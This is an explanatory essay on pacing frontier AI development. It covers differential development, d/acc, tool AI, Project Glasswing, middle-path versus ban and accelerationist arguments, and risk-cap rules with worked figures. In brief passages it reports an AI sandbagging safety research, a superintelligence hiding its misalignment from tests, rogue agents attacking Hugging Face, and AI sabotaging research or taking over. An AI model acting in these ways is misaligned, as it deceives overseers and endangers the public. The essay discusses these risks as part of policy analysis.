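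A threat to restart the race may not be believable either. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a violation by racing, so its rival can cheat without fear. In Gan's model, about six months of safety research make a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement then lasts only until month ten. If racing is much less dangerous, the countries gain too little from a pause to justify the inspections. Carlsmith mentions another deterrent, building approved data centres where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down. Carrying out that threat would not require anyone to restart the race, but it could start a war.

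## Would changing the order of technologies work better than changing the speed?

A pause can fail because one rival cheats, but a country can secure its power grid or prepare to make vaccines whatever its rivals do. This is part of the appeal of differential technological development, a term from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought governments probably could not stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective, but they could influence how fast each technology develops, and therefore which comes first. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

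Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue for getting superintelligence early. People would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and it could help them defend against other technologies, such as microscopic self-replicating machines, which would do little to make superintelligence safer. This reasoning can therefore favour faster AI, unless people would be better prepared for superintelligence if it came later.

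### Why the gap matters

Suppose, with invented figures, that it is the start of 2027. AI that can help an amateur design a deadly pathogen will arrive in 2029, and the vaccine factories and air filters that could contain an outbreak will be ready in 2032. If the hazard rate is 2 percent a year in the three years between and negligible otherwise, the chance of catastrophe is 5.8 percent.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection is ready | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
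|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | 2032 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Both arrive three years later | 2032 | 2035 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Both develop half as fast | 2031 | 2037 | 6 | 11.3% |
| Both develop twice as fast | 2028 | Mid-2029 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Only AI develops twice as fast | 2028 | 2032 | 4 | 7.7% |
| Only AI develops half as fast | 2031 | 2032 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Only protection develops twice as fast | 2029 | Mid-2029 | 0.5 | 1.0% |

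In this example, delaying everything by three years doesn't change the danger, and slowing everything down increases it, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk. Speeding up only the protection works best, and slowing only the AI works nearly as well. Bostrom's original definition of differential technological development includes both approaches.

The order can also determine whether a technology is dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. Similarly, long-range missiles are less threatening if countries have an effective shield before anyone deploys the missiles. But building the shield first can backfire between rival states, because the shield also protects a country that strikes first.

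### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a wider programme around this idea. Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in response to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology. Buterin shares the enthusiasm but wants to direct it towards defence against physical attacks, disease, hacking and manipulation. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, but also decentralised, democratic and differential.

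Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, gives two reasons to pursue defence and decentralisation together. If attacking is easy, people live in constant danger until someone offers to protect them and takes permanent control. But a central authority can also be the source of the danger. Buterin's example is Covid, which he thinks government-funded research may have caused, and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognise as airborne. Good defences would therefore reduce the need for the surveillance and world authority that Bostrom considers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

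Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 to show how this might work. Buildings already filter their air, and a software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus almost immediately. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease disappears within two months. None of these measures has to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, filters might halve that to 1.5, and the precautions might cut it by another 40 percent, to 0.9. Below one, the outbreak shrinks, regardless of who started it or whether AI helped them.

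Such defences are hard to make money from. Clean air protects everyone in a building, including people who didn't pay for it, so companies have less reason to supply it than to sell a more capable AI. Buterin wants better ways of funding such public goods. He also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

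### Using AI to make AI safer

Developers can also change the order by choosing what their AI works on. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith notes that an AI that can help build its successor can also study how models behave, find flaws in software, monitor other AI systems or design inspections that rivals would accept. Carlsmith wants developers to put enough AI work into safety to stay ahead of the dangers of each new generation, or at least to know when to stop.

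He thinks the best opportunity may be a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety dramatically but could not yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. If people can slow AI down for only a limited time, he suggests they consider doing it then. But the sweet spot may be short. If it covers a fourfold increase in METR's time horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would pass through it in about seven months. To make it last two years, developers would have to improve AI less than a third as fast.

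Another problem is that any AI able to transform safety research might already be too dangerous to use. A misaligned AI might deliberately do bad safety research while working well on everything else. Even with a cooperative AI, people may struggle to tell good safety research from bad. The Claude agents that did so well in Anthropic's supervision experiment had a clear score to improve, which a lot of safety research lacks.

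### Building tools instead of AGI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that companies build powerful tools but stop short of AGI. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. A program that bids at auctions is autonomous, but it does only one simple thing. AlphaGo plays Go extremely well but can do nothing else. Aguirre would allow carefully managed systems that combine two of the three properties, but not ones that have all three at or above the level of the best people.

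Narrow tools can be very useful without much computing. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Aguirre thinks scientists with such tools could deliver most of what people want from AGI, but admits that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He also wants each autonomous system to come with a guarantee, such as a calculated chance that it will do something it shouldn't, as engineers provide in other industries where failures can kill. Nobody can yet calculate that chance for a large language model.

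The three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre concedes that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people could not easily make autonomous. Developers could train a system to plan poorly, or build one that answers questions but avoids recommending actions. Either approach would make the system less useful, so Aguirre relies on limits on computing power as a backstop.

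### A test in software security

Software security offers a direct test of whether defenders can use AI to get ahead of attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an initial group of about 50 selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it had not released to the public, and committed $100 million in free use. By May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

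Fixing the flaws was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked for fewer reports because they could not keep up. Businesses, by contrast, used another Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

The number of fixes was low partly because the usual 90-day period before disclosure had not ended. Still, Anthropic estimated that its scans had found nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws, which would take maintainers almost eight months to fix even at 500 a month. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. It predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12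 months, so the backlog could take up much or all of the defenders' head start. A week after the announcement, Anthropic itself publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic argues that publishing the details before people install the fixes would help attackers. It also acknowledges that many models already on sale can find large numbers of flaws, although they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Defenders could therefore probably have found some of the same flaws without Mythos, and part of the benefit of restricting it came from holding back attackers.

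Defenders lose much of their head start if a flaw leaks before a fix is ready. According to Anthropic, serious flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to fix on average, and users then have to install the fix. Suppose a flaw in software used by millions of websites leaks on the day researchers find it, and attackers with AI need two days to turn it into an attack. If the fix takes two weeks to write and another week to install, the sites are exposed for 19 days.

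Finding a flaw first is therefore not enough. Until a repair is ready, site owners can limit the damage with precautions that don't depend on any single fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. They could also take the most exposed services offline.

### Why protection may not get ahead

Much research helps attackers as well as defenders, and safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the extra revenue can pay for the next model. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Such research can still be worthwhile if it speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger. For example, a discovery that brings protection forward by a year and the danger forward by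 three months shortens the gap by nine months.

Some dangers may have no defence. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group cause catastrophic damage. If there were no defence against one of them, the only remedy would be to avoid the research that leads to it. Nobody knows how many such recipes exist, if any.

A superintelligence might also get around defences that work against people. Buterin proposes defending against the likely methods of an AI takeover, for example with better cybersecurity to stop hacking and better disease protection to stop an engineered plague. Nielsen notes that it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover a method people can already describe in detail. A superintelligence might therefore use one that nobody has prepared for. Strong defences would still help against weaker AI systems and human attackers.

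Competition also rewards the combination of properties that Aguirre wants to avoid. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions. The executive has to do the same to keep up, and eventually does little more than approve what the AI recommends. Military commanders would face similar pressure. Companies are already building general systems that act on their own, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so switching to tool AI would now mean giving up systems they already have as well as ones they hope to build.

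### When a better order needs a slowdown

Changing the order of technologies can be enough when people can prepare the protection before the danger arrives. A company that can find and fix flaws in its own software within weeks may not need anyone to slow AI down. But vaccine factories, clinical trials and new laws take much longer, and AI may not speed them up as much as it speeds up AI research.

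Faster research can reverse a good order. Suppose that, without AI's help, researchers would need five years to build superintelligence and four to learn how to control it. If AI makes the work on capabilities ten times as fast but the safety work only four times as fast, superintelligence takes six months and the safety work takes a year, so it finishes six months too late. Developers could give the safety work more people and computing power, but if that did not close the gap, they would have to delay superintelligence. As Carlsmith argues, even if AI does most of the safety research, the time available for it still matters.

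Buterin found a similar criticism of his 2023 essay the most compelling. The criticism is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people may not be able to build good enough defences in time. He would start with legal liability, but if convinced that this wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Buterin regards this as a stopgap because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, so the defences would have to be ready by the time laptops caught up.

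Carlsmith's sweet spot is a reason to save a slowdown for when AI can do the most for safety. But he also warns that people who race until then may not slow down in time, and he says earlier slowdowns could make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice.

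## How is the case for a middle path argued, and what do its critics reply?

Carlsmith's advice to practise slowing down early belongs to a wider case for a middle path, on which AI keeps advancing but more slowly where the danger is greatest. The case has five premises:

1. At full speed, the risk of an existential catastrophe is large, and it grows more than in proportion to the pace.
2. Developers and governments can turn extra time into safety.
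3. Stopping for good, or for a very long time, has serious costs.
4. The leading developers have room to slow down without losing to someone worse.
5. Evidence will arrive that lets people adjust the pace.

If all five are true, pacing is better than either racing or stopping. If one is false, the best alternative depends on which one:

| False premise | What follows |
|---|---|
| The risk is large and rises steeply with pace | If the risk is small, there is little reason to slow down. If it is large but doesn't depend on pace, slowing down helps only if safety research uses the time. |
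| Extra time brings safety | Slowing down helps only by making developers less hasty. If haste isn't a problem either, the choice is between going ahead and never building superintelligence. |
| A long stop is costly | Developers should stop until they can show that going on is safe. |
| There is room to slow down | A country has to reach an agreement with its rivals first, or race. |
| Useful evidence will arrive | Governments have to fix a speed in advance, or stop. |

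The case can hold without part of the first premise. In Gan's model, speed itself adds no danger, but slowing down still helps because it gives researchers time to make later AI models safer.

The premise about evidence is questionable. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that the science of risk assessment can settle which models are too dangerous, and expects contested judgement calls. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its intelligence and its misalignment, so a model that tests well could be safe or could be hiding something. Accidents are harder to hide, but a regulator who waits for them acts only after the damage is done.

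### Three kinds of middle path

A middle path could mean a steady, moderate speed all the way to superintelligence. It could also mean going fast while AI is fairly safe and slowing down for the final stretch, as Bostrom suggests. Or it could mean tying the pace to evidence, slowing down when tests or accidents reveal a danger and speeding up when safety research catches up.

An example with invented figures shows how these compare. Suppose AI must pass through two stages, each taking a year at full speed, and people are willing to accept a delay of two years in total. At full speed, the easier stage has a cumulative hazard of 0.05 and the dangerous one 0.45. Going through a stage at half speed halves its hazard.

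| Schedule | Years in the easier stage | Years in the dangerous stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 1 | 39% |
| Steady, moderate speed | 2 | 2 | 22% |
| Slow only in the dangerous stage | 1 | 3 | 18% |
| Slow only in the easier stage, by mistake | 3 | 1 | 37% |

Spending all the extra time in the dangerous stage works best, but spending it all in the wrong stage is hardly better than not slowing down. A steady speed is a reasonable choice for people who don't know which stage is dangerous. Tests used to choose the stage would have to be right about four times in five to do better than a steady speed. The example leaves out state risk, which would count somewhat against slowing down late, because people would then spend longer living with more capable AI.

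Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) believes AI has already reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". His proposal is therefore closest to a slow final stretch that starts now, although he also wants governments to be able to adjust the pace.

### Why the middle is not automatically right

A position is not right merely because it lies between two others. If campaigners for a ten-year ban began asking for a fifty-year one, the midpoint between their demand and full speed would move, even though AI would be no more dangerous than before.

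A compromise can also be worse than either alternative. A country might slow down enough for a rival to catch up but not enough to make its own AI much safer. A domestic limit on monthly risk backfired in Gan's two-country model largely for this reason.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in very thick fog, where the only safe thing to do is stop. He first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to about 50, but after reading the November essay he revised that figure to 85.

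The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that stopping is always right. Drivers are safe at any speed that lets them stop within the distance they can see. In Häggström's fog that distance is nearly zero. If developers can see some way ahead, by testing each model before they build the next, there is a safe speed above zero, though it might be much lower than halfway between racing and stopping.

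### Why Amodei came to favour pacing

Amodei thinks the pause campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense at the time because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyber attacks. He compares studying their misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong.

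Two things changed Amodei's mind in 2026. The first was that AI began to advance much faster from about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast may be wrong, but it only requires the agents to become more capable, not more misaligned than they were in July.

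Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. It would also give the public longer to decide how to use the technology. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪的响指* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, lists four uses for that time: running AI development more carefully, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. According to the commentary, all four take time that extra money cannot replace. If so, increasing the safety budget would not remove the need to slow down.

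In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI would be infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. He argues that developers' choices change the chance of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

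Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but argues it doesn't follow that careful work and moderate caution are enough for superintelligence.

### Whether a year or two is enough

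How much a year or two would reduce the risk depends on how productive safety research is. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves each year, it falls to 12.5 percent in two years. If it falls by only a twentieth each year, it is still about 45 percent after two years.

Lifland expects slow progress. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with the research. It proposes that developers pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

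Amodei's proposals might not delay AI by the year or two he asks for. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds a 60-day wait to the AI Futures Project's model and finds that superintelligence arrives about four months later. The delay is short because research continues with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. Pacing could cause a longer delay, because Amodei also calls for other measures and the agency in charge could lengthen the wait.

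A country that slows down alone also cannot gain more delay than the length of its lead before its rival catches up. Suppose the rival is seven months behind and continues at full speed. If the leader halves its speed, the rival catches up after 14 months, and the leader has by then delayed its own progress by seven months. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after seven months, so the delay is the same. The leader can gain more only if the rival slows down too, as one that depends on copying the leader would.

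A two-year delay therefore probably needs an agreement, a much weaker rival, or both. Amodei wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls on chips, and he welcomes a White House plan for a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland objects that reasonable precautions will not be enough.

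### Building the means to slow down

People who disagree about the right pace can still agree that someone should be able to change it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers were concerned that competition and automated research together would push AI forward too fast. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reported on the letter the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324 a few days later.

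Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It is therefore good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but not that they agree on when to use it.

The middle path also has some support in the AI industry and among state lawmakers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading proponent of faster AI, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework that would last until progress on safety had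 clearly overtaken the race for more capable AI.

Carlsmith calls this work "building the brakes". He argues from the possibility that humanity will survive only if it slows AI down considerably. Some opponents of restraint accept that this possibility is realistic, and Carlsmith writes that their position in that scenario amounts to "our plan is to die". He suggests that those who don't accept it ask themselves what evidence would change their minds, and whether they would want brakes if it appeared.

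This argument needs fewer premises than the case for slowing down now. Brakes could be worth having even if the chance of needing them were 10 percent, provided that building them took few resources and nobody abused them. Abuse is a concern because anyone able to stop AI everywhere could also decide who may build it. Carlsmith accepts that some forms of restraint could do more harm than good, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. He also disagrees with campaigners who would give up on technical safety research and work almost entirely on restraint.

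### The case for a global ban

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the middle path because they think reaching superintelligence a year or two later would only postpone human extinction. Their MIRI colleagues Barnett and Scher set out the alternative in more detail in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it. Governments would later use it to halt frontier AI development worldwide until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

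Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other futures and judge that only the halt has an acceptable risk of catastrophe:

| Scenario | Losing control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The United States races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
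| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements. They also acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. None of the four scenarios is an agreed slowdown in which the best AI keeps improving, so the comparison doesn't show that a halt is better than pacing.

Amodei replies that nobody could enforce a ban and that its supporters trust theory too much. In an earlier essay, which Häggström quotes, Amodei says that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about it turn out to be wrong. Häggström answers that everyone knows reality is complicated, and that if Amodei's experience shows the complications will favour humanity, he should explain how. Häggström is right that uncertainty alone is not reassuring, but uncertainty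 also makes it hard to justify being nearly certain of extinction.

A ban can resemble a pace tied to evidence, because it need not be permanent. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which had over 50,000 signatures according to the AI Safety Newsletter, called for a prohibition on superintelligence that would end once scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. A ban makes developers wait until they can show that the next step is safe, while most pacing proposals let them continue, more slowly, unless someone finds a reason to stop. A ban makes more sense if humanity could not recover from the first serious failure, and pacing makes more sense if smaller failures would come first.

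### The case against slowing down

Accelerationists think the middle path gives up too much. In the 2023 manifesto that prompted Buterin's essay on defence, Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI would cause deaths it could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. This objection is serious, and supporters of pacing who ignore it understate the harm of delay. But those deaths are a reason for speed only if AI goes well. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.1 percent sees almost no benefit in waiting, so much of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

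One can also support pacing for the sake of progress, an idea that Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Suppose a terrible accident would lead governments to ban advanced AI for ten years. Slowing down for a year would then bring AI's benefits sooner on average if it cut the chance of such an accident by more than ten percentage points.

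David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". He regards safety as the developers' job. Developers do have the most control over their own systems, but when those systems fail, much of the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face. The threat of lawsuits helps to correct this, and Amodei wants to keep it alongside new regulation. But nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so lawsuits alone are not enough.

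Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Häggström makes nearly the same demand for the opposite reason. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander opposes it, and Mowshowitz and Buterin have defended it against his criticism.

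Companies don't need permission to slow down alone, and Anthropic has begun to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow. Häggström calculates that if Anthropic is six Claude generations away from losing control, the 14-day waits add 84 days in total.

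AI companies may well need the government's help to slow down together. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without it, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Carlsmith distinguishes between a leader that uses its lead to work on safety and a company that drops out of the race. A lead may last only a few months, while a company that drops out leaves the others to create the same danger, though it could still do safety research for everyone. In Gan's model of three companies, one company slowing down alone had a benefit too large to dismiss, but much smaller than that of a common rule.

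### Doubts about the companies' motives

Many critics suspect that pacing would mainly help the companies that propose it, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks sees the alarm itself as a ploy. He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which prompted new calls for AI reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Carney thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big companies originated these rules (2026, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*).

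Critics are also suspicious of the timing. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, says that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. 凤凰网 points out that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $17 billion between April and May 2026, but by only $5 billion between June and July. Its commentary suggests that when the leading companies all ask to slow down, either there is serious danger ahead or the front-runner wants to make its lead permanent, and that both may be true.

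In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. In his view, Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, whereas Altman said that OpenAI would not go public this year because of the controversy over safety. Karpf mainly objects that Amodei wants people to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. He adds that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring its competitors to adopt tests and audits that it already uses.

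None of this shows that the argument for pacing is wrong, because a self-interested person can still be right about a danger. The state lawmakers and MIRI also want restraint, and they have no frontier model to sell. Some of what Amodei asks for would be odd in a plan to protect Anthropic. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits.

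Motives do matter in deciding whom to trust to slow AI development. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because they have the force of law and large fines behind them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for the same work, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company pays them well, they are not independent. Amodei now wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company. That answers the point about legal force, but the evaluators would still need an employer that doesn't depend on the companies they inspect.

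## Which rules could set the pace, and what would they achieve?

Evaluators inside an AI company can slow it down only if they have a rule to enforce. Most of the rules proposed in 2026 would limit how companies use their computing power, which models they may use for research, how capable their models may become, or how much risk they may take.

### Four ways to slow a company down

In August 2026, shortly after the employees' open letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American regulation. The group calls its proposals tentative and would start with whatever is easiest to put in place.

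The easiest rule is a pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep earning money but could not train better models. Companies could partly get around the pause by generating training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

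Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making AI more capable. The safety research has to be public because much research improves both safety and capability, and an auditor would struggle to tell which one a company was pursuing. If a company passed off capability research as safety research, it would pay for the work and its competitors would get the results free. But researchers might avoid using the company's best code for fear of revealing it, which would make their findings less relevant to real systems. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

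The government could instead limit which models do AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get each new model before that model helped build the next one. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals to the next model. It would slow progress most if AI were improving itself rapidly, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object. The group recommends choosing either this lag or the minimum shares, not both.

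The group prefers a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would limit it to, say, 1 percent a month. A company could stay under the cap by slowing down. It could also use safer but less efficient methods or withdraw a model that misbehaved, neither of which the other rules reward. The drawback is that the cap depends entirely on the assessors' judgement.

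### What 1 percent a month adds up to

For an example 18-month takeoff, the AI Futures Project estimates that a risk cap could lower the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

With three companies at 1 percent a month each, the combined hazard is 3 percent a month. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, so the companies would reach it in

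0.51 ÷ 0.03 = 17 months

That is slightly less time than the takeoff lasts at full speed, and a slowdown would lengthen the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted 30 months and every company stayed at the cap throughout, the chance of catastrophe would be 59 percent. To keep that chance at 40 percent, each company would have to average under 0.6 percent a month. The group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so a company could be far below the cap at first and close to it near the end.

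A cap of 1 percent a month is very lax by the standards of other industries. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, the group thinks companies might find the cap extremely difficult to meet. For instance, they would need plans for a training run that produced a much more capable model than expected.

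### When a risk cap and a deadline conflict

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a government that slows its own companies can promise both that the danger will stay below a limit and that the delay will not give a rival the lead.

The model follows a leading developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which makes every later model safer. The hazard each month is

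(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

so adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from a given model at a given speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and more capable models do research faster.

Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, the developer spends half its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, because capability rises so fast then. The risk ceiling is a hazard of about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline allows each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late, which gives the developer at most 30 months.

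The final model is the hardest to make safe enough. Operating it without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer has to halve the hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the developer's computing power goes to safety research, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum rises to 34 months, and the developer can't keep both promises under any rule.

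One policy that can keep both is to learn first and develop later. The developer uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so work that would have taken half of the original capacity takes only an eighth of the new capacity, and the rest can go to safety. This works as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

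Customers would get no service for the first 30 months, but they would lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, because most of that value arrives at the end, when AI is much better and more plentiful. A real company with no revenue for 30 months could hardly keep doubling its computing power. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning is enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

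The 18 months, the 75 percent, the 40 percent and the year of delay are all the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these results are not forecasts. Gan works out the productivity of safety research by taking the Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk to 40 percent and treating that regulation as equivalent to a year's pause. Nobody has measured the actual productivity. Gan also cites lower estimates of the danger, including 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum of 17 months of safety research would fall to about 6.

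Without a good estimate of that productivity, a government has to choose between a predictable delay and a predictable level of danger. It can predict the delay, but not the danger, if it sets rules for how companies use their computing power. If it sets a target level of danger instead, the delay could last much longer than planned.

### Where each rule slows AI down

Rules that cause the same total delay can add the time at very different stages. Gan adjusts several rules so that each delays the end of the dangerous period by a year. From Gan's equations, one can calculate how long AI then spends in each half of the capability range:

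| Rule | Months in the lower half | Months in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15 | 3 |
| One-year pause early on | 27 | 3 |
| Minimum shares that leave 7.7% for capability research | 26 | 4 |
| Research only with models at least 21 months old | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Risk cap | 17 | 13 |

Minimum shares add little time at the end because computing power keeps growing. When AI reaches the upper half under a minimum share, the developer has over three times as much computing power as it would have had at the same stage at full speed, so even a small share supports a lot of research. The risk cap has no effect for the first 13 months, then slows AI down where most of the danger is. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap partly for this reason. Late in the process, going too fast is more dangerous, and the AI available to help with safety research is more capable.

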